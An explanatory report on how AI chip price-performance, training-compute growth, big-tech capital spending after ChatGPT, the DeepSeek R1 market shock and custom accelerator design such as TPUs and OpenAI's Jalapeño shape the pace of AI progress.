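# How custom chips, big-company investment and funding surges affect the pace of AI progress, and the risks

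## How do chips and money become AI capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on models, which are very large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts over weeks or months until they turn an input into a useful output. Building a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does running it for millions of users. Developers do that arithmetic on specialised chips, which are expensive and scarce. The pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on how fast the chips improve and how much companies will spend on them.

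Several supply-side changes can speed up AI progress. A company can design chips around its own AI work and get more computing power for its money. Large technology companies can outspend one another on data centres. A popular product can also attract investors, as happened after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In each case, money buys chips, the chips provide computing power, and developers combine that power with data and methods to build a more capable model.

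### From dollars to chips

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model by adjusting it on data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. Both need AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs. A custom chip is an AI chip designed by or for one company to suit its own work, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

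Most chip designers do not manufacture their own chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. TSMC also connects each processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor to supply it with data.

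AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on specification sheets, and performance in real work can differ considerably. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

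Spending on chips and data centres is capital spending, which means it goes into long-lived assets. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has a capital cost of $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. An actual H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, but that price excludes the servers, networking and building.

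Chip buyers care about price-performance, the computing power they get per dollar spent on chips. Nvidia's top chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI has a broader measure that covers the period since 2023. It divides the total computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. On this measure, price-performance rose by a factor of about 1.49 a year through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 1.36 to 1.66.

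Computing power per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most of the spending. Custom chips look even better in these data. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, while a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. The comparison favors Google, however, because Epoch AI prices a TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and an Nvidia chip at what outside customers pay Nvidia.

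### From chips to training compute

Once a developer has the chips, the compute of a training run follows from an accounting identity:

**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used × training time**

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend this formula for estimating the compute of models whose developers do not disclose it. The formula's third term, utilisation, accounts for chips spending much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Each V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, so the run took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest known run on Epoch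 AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times as much.

It helps to rewrite the identity in terms of money. The number of chips times the speed of each equals the dollars spent on chips times their price-performance. Training compute is therefore also spending × price-performance × utilisation × time, and in this form one can see where each driver enters:

- Custom chips act on price-performance, since the owner avoids Nvidia's margin. They may also raise utilisation if the design suits the owner's models.
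- Spending by large companies acts on the number of chips.
- Funding after a product success acts on the number of chips as well, but through rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains, so their investors' money reaches the chips by way of the cloud companies.

Total chip sales are only a loose guide to the size of the next model, because not all AI chips are used for frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, the frontier labs that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, probably used less than half. OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and R&D in 2025, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

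### How fast each factor grows

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence range 4× to 6×), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen roughly ten-thousandfold over the period. Epoch AI finds a slightly lower rate of 4.4× a year for notable AI models of every kind since 2010.

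An older analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth into its factors. It covers the ten largest models at each date since 2018 and fits a separate trend to each term of the identity except utilisation. The shares in the last column are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
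| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65× a year, well short of 5×. Over five years, 3.65× a year compounds to a 650-fold increase and 5× to a 3,100-fold increase, so the gap needs an explanation.

Missing data account for the first part of the gap. Epoch AI fitted each factor's trend to the models that had a figure for it, so the set of models differed between trends. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the 4.17× that Epoch AI obtained by fitting recorded training compute directly. The remaining step, from about 4.2× to 5×, probably comes from the choice of models and years, since the headline figure follows only the five largest language models, starts in 2020 and includes newer releases. Better utilisation may also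 contribute a little. It rose perhaps 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate. The ranges around 4.17× and 5× overlap, and Epoch AI, in an earlier review that compared several samples, recommended quoting the trend as 4–5×.

The figure for faster chips also depends on the measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the largest AI clusters grew 2.5× a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip at 16-bit arithmetic both grew 1.6× a year. Epoch AI's split also gives 1.6× for chip speed if the series starts in 2017 instead of 2018. The 1.49× figure for price-performance differs from both because it measures performance per dollar and includes chips bought for inference.

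The money version of the identity provides a check on the headline figure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5× a year. Multiplying by 1.49× for price-performance gives 5.2×, very near the headline figure. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave cost growth of only 2.4× in September 2025, which would yield 3.6×. But higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute on either estimate (about 70% with the lower one and 76% with the higher), and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. At the recent rate, better chips alone would take about four years to deliver the fivefold increase that developers have been getting every year.

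Two of these trends look hard to sustain. Training time cannot lengthen indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods to overtake an earlier run. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. It estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

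The other trend is frontier labs' growing share of the world's AI chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023 after ChatGPT's success. The computing power used in training runs has been growing twice as fast, and longer runs cover only part of the difference. The rest has to come from frontier labs using a larger share of the total, which can't continue indefinitely.

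### From compute to a more capable model

A language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to set out this pattern systematically. It found that loss follows a power law, L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers loss by only about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. With compute growing 5× a year, the formula implies that loss falls by about 8% a year. Later studies, surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), mostly give exponents between 0.05 and 0.07, or about 0.12 in a fit that allows for a floor below which loss cannot go. The curves are regular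 enough that OpenAI predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the curves are empirical, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can change from one setting to another.

The power law holds only if nothing else is in short supply. A model needs enough parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and enough data, and researchers at first got the balance between them wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into size, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times the data. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind tested this with its Chinchilla model,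 which used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam-style test.

Gains like that are algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that achieve the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's working estimate is 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. Multiplying compute by this gain gives effective compute, which on the central figures would be growing about 15× a year. Algorithmic progress also depends on the chip supply, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on the same chips. Models seem to suffer when developers run too few of these experiments. In the initial stage of training, xAI used more data for Grok 4 than had been used for any earlier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports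 that evaluators nevertheless did not find it markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

The biggest recent change in method came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for a model's ability. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

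Returns on compute in this stage follow a different, S-shaped curve, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Success rates climb slowly at first, then quickly, and finally level off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the levelling-off usually lies beyond most developers' budgets, and that a simpler rule fits about as well before that point. Under this rule, each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the success rate rises by the same number of points, so steady improvement requires geometric growth in compute here too. Forecasts from these curves are reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute already used, but less reliable for coding and planning.

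## What did the success of ChatGPT do to AI funding?

In 2022, the largest owners of data centres spent about $159 billion on capital projects of every kind, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Many accounts trace the increase to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. The dates fit that explanation fairly well, but the spending fits it less well because AI developers were already scaling up fast before the release, and the big companies as a group spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022.

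### The first months

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months (cited in Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI and Firm Values*). Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million, and the World Wide Web took seven. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

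Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that the company regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Chief executive Sundar Pichai upended existing plans in order to speed up AI work. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reported the following month that he had also called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings.

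Google already had the technology to compete with ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had a chatbot that it was holding back because of quality problems. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched that chatbot a few months later. Pichai has an interest in describing the contest as close, but if his estimate is right, ChatGPT brought the public chatbot forward by months and mainly changed how risky Google thought it was to wait. Google later put similar pressure on OpenAI. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3 model and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

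Investors moved quickly too. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to a Quartz retrospective, and private funding has since reached a scale once typical of public companies. Goldman reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, about ten times what it expected ChatGPT to earn that year.

The first large sums appeared in Nvidia's public accounts. For the three months to April 30, 2023, NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion, 13% lower than a year earlier because sales of gaming chips had slumped. Data-centre revenue, however, was a record $4.28 billion, and the company forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, an increase of 53%. It credited a steep rise in demand for generative AI, and its shares rose more than 23% in after-hours trading, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*.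 Revenue for the full financial year, which ended in January 2024, rose 126% to $60.9 billion, NVIDIA (2024) reported. Revenue in the final quarter was $22.1 billion, three times as much as in the first.

### Capital spending from 2022 to 2026

The large technology companies were slower to respond. The table gives Vanguard's yearly spending totals up to 2025 and, for 2026, Fitzgerald's total of the companies' own guidance. The last column shows what spending would have been if it had kept growing at its 2020–2022 rate of 28% a year.

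| Year | Capital spending ($bn) | Change on the year | At the 2020–2022 growth rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 204 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 261 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 334 |
| 2026 (guidance) | 720–740 | +73% to +78% | 427 |

The biggest companies' spending did not pass its old trend until 2025, the third year after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the trend is based on only two years of growth, and the pandemic had raised demand for cloud services in both. But it rules out an immediate jump in spending after the release.

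The big technology companies reacted at very different speeds. Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, saw the demand first and raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Meta cut its spending that year while it shifted its plans towards AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cut its spending for the first time. Despite its code red, Google took more than a year to speed up construction noticeably, then increased spending by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025.

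Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, growing by about $34 billion. Over almost the same twelve months, Vanguard's total for spending by the big companies, which are Nvidia's largest customers, fell by $5 billion. The extra money must have come both from these companies shifting their existing budgets from ordinary servers and buildings to AI chips and from purchases by companies outside the group.

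The four companies' total spending has grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 84% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and equal to 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The quarterly figures below are from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's, which is from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

| Company | 2025 ($bn) | Third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Guidance for 2026 ($bn) |
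|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Google | 91.5 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118.0 | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416.4 | 210.2 | 720–740 |

In January 2026 the combined guidance was about $640 billion. It peaked in July at $720–745 billion and slipped in October, when Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This spending has concentrated American corporate investment more in a few firms. The four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

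These totals overstate spending on AI by an unknown amount. Amazon's figure for 2025 includes about $38 billion for warehouses, vehicles and other non-AWS spending, and none of the companies discloses its AI spending. The companies also define capital spending differently. Epoch AI built a more consistent series from regulatory filings by adding cash purchases of property and equipment to new finance leases, which are long leases that work much like purchases on credit. With Oracle included, that series grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%.

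### How a popular product turns into data centres

Before ChatGPT, a lab could show its backers that larger models predicted text better, but not how many people would use one. GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to software developers since 2020, had drawn far less attention than ChatGPT did in late 2022. ChatGPT's user numbers gave backers evidence of demand that technical results had not provided.

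When a company's board approves a data centre, it is betting on demand several years ahead. Epoch AI estimates that a site drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, and Google expects its servers to last about six years. ChatGPT's success gave boards evidence that the demand existed and a new reason to fear not investing. For Google, the product at risk was search, its main business.

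Popularity then changes what the compute is for. Managers can cap the number of chips a research group uses for experiments, but a product needs chips for every answer it gives. Its compute bill therefore grows with its audience, and the company has to order capacity ahead of time or turn customers away. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, an example of how large this growth can be, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that annual rate, its spending is about ninety times the 2023 level. Because most of the same chips can also train models, the capacity a company buys to serve users can help it build its next system.

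This account fits the order of events in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's sales jumped first because companies can redirect chip orders within months, while total capital spending rose later because new buildings take years. Spending still depends partly on investors' patience, which has limits. After the results for the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day. Its profit and revenue had fallen short of forecasts, even though cloud revenue had more than doubled.

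### Would the money have come anyway?

Training compute was already growing rapidly before ChatGPT, and later estimates show little acceleration. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It found that compute had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months from then on, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many estimates, running to May 2024, and found growth of 4.1× a year since 2010 and 4.4× a year after February 2022.

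The trend in training compute from before ChatGPT would have roughly predicted the size of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4× a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, which is between the two. The same method also comes close for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced a year after its code red.

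ChatGPT may still have made a difference. The confidence range for growth after February 2022 runs from 1.5× to 11.8× a year, which is wide enough to allow for a large change in either direction, and Epoch AI says it can't rule out an acceleration.

The other reason is that staying on an exponential trend gets harder. The Stanford AI Index put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $79 million, as cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). At Epoch AI's two estimates of cost growth, 2.4× and 3.5× a year, a single run would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.4 billion three years later. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser, whose analysis Sevilla and colleagues summarise, judged the pace unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty, and thought a slowdown might already have begun. On this view, the new money mainly kept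 growth from slowing rather than speeding it up. The claim is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had flopped, but rising costs make it plausible.

Chip sales show a clearer break. According to Epoch AI's figures, newly sold computing power grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. At either of those slower rates, a sixfold increase takes about two years. Because growth then returned to near its old pace, 2023 looks like a one-time gain of roughly an extra year's growth rather than the start of a permanently faster rate. Spending still had to accelerate, because each further multiple of a larger base costs more.

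Epoch AI credits the surge to ChatGPT and GPT-4 together, with Nvidia's new H100 chip in the lead. How much belongs to each?

Share prices help to isolate ChatGPT's effect, because markets react in days and GPT-4 did not appear until March 14, 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT could help with each of 19,265 work tasks in 923 occupations. They combined these judgments with data on the occupations at each listed American firm, then sorted the firms into five groups by their workers' exposure to ChatGPT. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed group beat those in the least exposed by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% in all. The gap was not obviously opening before the release, did not close afterwards, and remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

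This is good evidence that investors changed their minds about AI in December 2022, before GPT-4 and before Nvidia's forecast. But it concerns firms that might save on labour by using AI, which are mostly not the firms that build or finance it, so it supports the "beliefs" step of the mechanism but is weak evidence about the sums that followed. Other studies found weaker or narrower effects. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) cites Pietrzak, who found minimal reaction to companies that mentioned ChatGPT in regulatory filings, and Bughin, who found significant gains only among firms with substantial AI investments. Later releases also moved prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure in the days around 29 frontier model releases.

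The H100 accounts for less of the surge than its prominence suggests. Price-performance was nearly flat in 2023, so buyers got more computing power mainly by spending more. They also wanted older chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Back* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its predecessor, Ampere, both led the growth in data-centre sales. The H100 probably mattered most for supply, because its speed let Nvidia deliver more computing power from a limited number of chips.

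Earlier scaling results help explain why labs were already enlarging their models and why executives believed that money could buy capability. But the main results dated from 2020, so they can't explain why chip orders jumped in 2023 rather than 2021. GPT-4's effect is the hardest to separate from ChatGPT's. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, too soon for the new money to have paid for its training, and it showed that the next step up in scale had worked. By the time Nvidia issued its forecast ten weeks later, both models had influenced buyers' expectations, and yearly or quarterly sales figures are too coarse to separate their effects. Google's emergency and the first movement in share prices can be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

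### DeepSeek and the fear of needing less

A public success may raise AI spending by revealing demand, but a success that suggests AI needs fewer chips might be expected to lower it. In January 2025, investors briefly bet that spending would fall for this reason.

On January 20 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for input and $2.19 for output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. The reported training costs were also low, at $5.6 million for the underlying model and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. The Stanford AI Index estimated that large Western models of the time cost between $79 million and $192 million to train. The $5.6 million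 left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek supplied most of its figures itself, and later analyses raised doubts about them, as Taboga points out.

The market took a week to respond to DeepSeek's model. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, and its loss of about $589 billion in value was then the largest one-day loss in stock market history, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As with ChatGPT, prices moved when the public took up the product, after specialists had already seen the model.

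Chip companies' shares fell further than technology shares in general. An index of semiconductor shares lost 9.1% and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0%, while Meta and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, rose by 1.9% and 0.2%. This is roughly what one would expect from news that AI needs less hardware, which hurts companies that sell chips and helps those that buy them. The evidence is only suggestive, because companies were also reporting earnings that week.

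In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Like R1, it was close to the frontier, but it was priced much like its Western rivals. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as it had after R1. But Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6% this time, while those of two competing Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga interprets the contrast as evidence that R1 gave investors new information about how much compute AI requires, whereas Kimi K3 mainly added another supplier. Other events in the same period also make the effect of the release harder to isolate, including a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

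Spending kept rising after the shock, despite predictions of a cut. Around the time of the shock, Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Alphabet ended up spending $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. By the third quarter of 2025, the four largest spenders were spending 76% more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 85%, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $81.6 billion a year later, according to NVIDIA's results.

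Taboga's explanation is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. If the compute needed for an answer falls by half, total demand for compute rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. Usage grew far more than that after R1. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly traffic went from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% of that traffic to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold. Reasoning models and agents contributed to the growth because they use many more tokens per task.

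OpenRouter is one marketplace and was growing in popularity, so these numbers exaggerate the rise in AI use as a whole. Cheaper models did not reduce spending, but it is unclear how much of the later increase they caused. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others announced Stargate, a plan to put $100 billion into data centres immediately and $500 billion over time, before most investors had noticed DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft slowed construction and abandoned leases in late 2024, before R1 existed, and soon changed course again.

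## What does a specialised chip gain, and where does the gain end?

DeepSeek lowered the cost of AI by changing how its models worked. Chip designers can also lower it by building processors that do fewer kinds of work. General-purpose processors devote much of their silicon and power to being able to run any program. Running a language model requires little of that flexibility, because nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and engineers know the order of the steps in advance.

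Specialisation brought very large efficiency gains at first. Google measured 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on its first TPU as on the processors it had been using. Jalapeño, which OpenAI unveiled in June 2026, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by OpenAI's own measurements. The advantage has shrunk largely because Nvidia's GPUs now use many of the same techniques.

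### How a grid of multipliers saves work

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that multiply and add. Before a calculation starts, the chip loads one of the model's parameters into each cell, where it stays. Input numbers then enter along one edge and move one cell further with each clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and sends the new sum down. Finished results come out at the bottom.

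A grid of 256 by 256 cells takes in 256 inputs and performs 65,536 multiplications each clock cycle. The chip fetches each input from memory once and uses it 256 times. This saves power because fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it.

A general-purpose processor also uses energy on control. It fetches and decodes instructions, predicts which will come next, and keeps copies of recent data in case the program needs them again. In a systolic array, one instruction starts many thousands of multiplications, so control uses almost no energy per multiplication.

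Using shorter numbers further reduces the circuitry and data movement needed. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers means combining 64 pairs of binary digits, while two 4-bit numbers need only 16, so the circuit can be much smaller. The chip also moves half as much data. Jalapeño's peak is 3.4 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13.4 quadrillion at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. H100-equivalents usually count 8-bit operations, so they understate Jalapeño's speed on 4-bit models.

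The grid itself wastes some capacity because a matrix rarely fits it exactly. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a grid 256 cells wide, which wastes 41% of the capacity. A grid 64 cells wide needs five passes and wastes 6%. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium have very large grids, and that Jalapeño avoids some of this waste by supporting smaller shapes.

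### Google's first TPU

Google began using the TPU in its data centres in 2015, and Jouppi and colleagues published measurements of it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). The chip had a single 256-by-256 grid of multiply-and-add units running at 700 million cycles per second. Its peak speed was 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip's area.

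Researchers compared Google's TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's demand for running trained networks. On average, the TPU ran them 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips.

Some of that gain came from using 8-bit numbers, for which the K80 had no fast mode. Some came from deadlines. One program had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which kept the K80 from collecting requests into large, efficient batches. As a result, the K80 reached 37% of its top speed on that program, while the TPU reached 80%.

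The TPU's slow memory, however, held back four of the six programs, and the researchers estimated that giving the chip the K80's faster memory would roughly triple its speed. Later TPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia added dedicated matrix multipliers called tensor cores to its GPUs from 2017, and later added support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so a new custom chip now competes with GPUs that are themselves fairly specialised.

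### The memory limit

A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory supplies them. Engineers express this with the roofline formula:

**attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the program does on each byte. If a program does few operations per byte, faster multipliers don't help.

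A chip does very few operations per byte of data moved when a model writes text for one user. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, give the general case. Multiplying a matrix of m × d parameters by the data for L tokens takes 2mdL operations and moves md + dL + mL numbers. For one token (L = 1), that is about two operations per number. A 4-bit number occupies half a byte, so the chip does about four operations per byte.

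A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the hardware has to read the whole model to write each token. With one trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the model occupies 0.5 TB. Jalapeño's memory delivers 15.4 TB per second, so one reading takes 32 milliseconds, which allows about 31 tokens per second. At 4 operations per byte read, the chip performs about 62 trillion operations per second, less than half a percent of its peak. In practice the model would need at least three Jalapeños, since each holds only 232 GB, and three would allow about 92 tokens per second.

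Nvidia's H200 in effect tests this limit, because it uses the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. It generates up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with Meta's Llama 70B model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Memory bandwidth rose only 1.4-fold, from 3.35 to 4.8 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The rest of the gain probably comes from memory capacity, which rose from 80 to 141 GB and left room to serve more users at once.

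The main way around the limit is to serve many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce everyone's next token. With 100 users, it does about 400 operations per byte. Jalapeño would reach its peak at about 870 operations per byte, or roughly 220 users, and Nvidia's GB300 at 1,875, or roughly 470 users.

Each user then waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. With five requests running at once, the system generated 161 tokens per second for each user. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 32 tokens per second and could wait nine seconds for the first token.

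Batching also does little to reduce the memory demands of each conversation. For every user, the system stores intermediate results from the text so far (the KV cache) and rereads them for each new token. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. At that length, the hardware spends most of its time moving data, and the cache can exceed a single chip's memory.

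Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). For a single user, this cuts the number of parameters the chips must read per token about 33-fold. But different users' tokens use different experts, so in a large batch the chips still read most of the model, and they do less arithmetic on each parameter than if every token used all of them.

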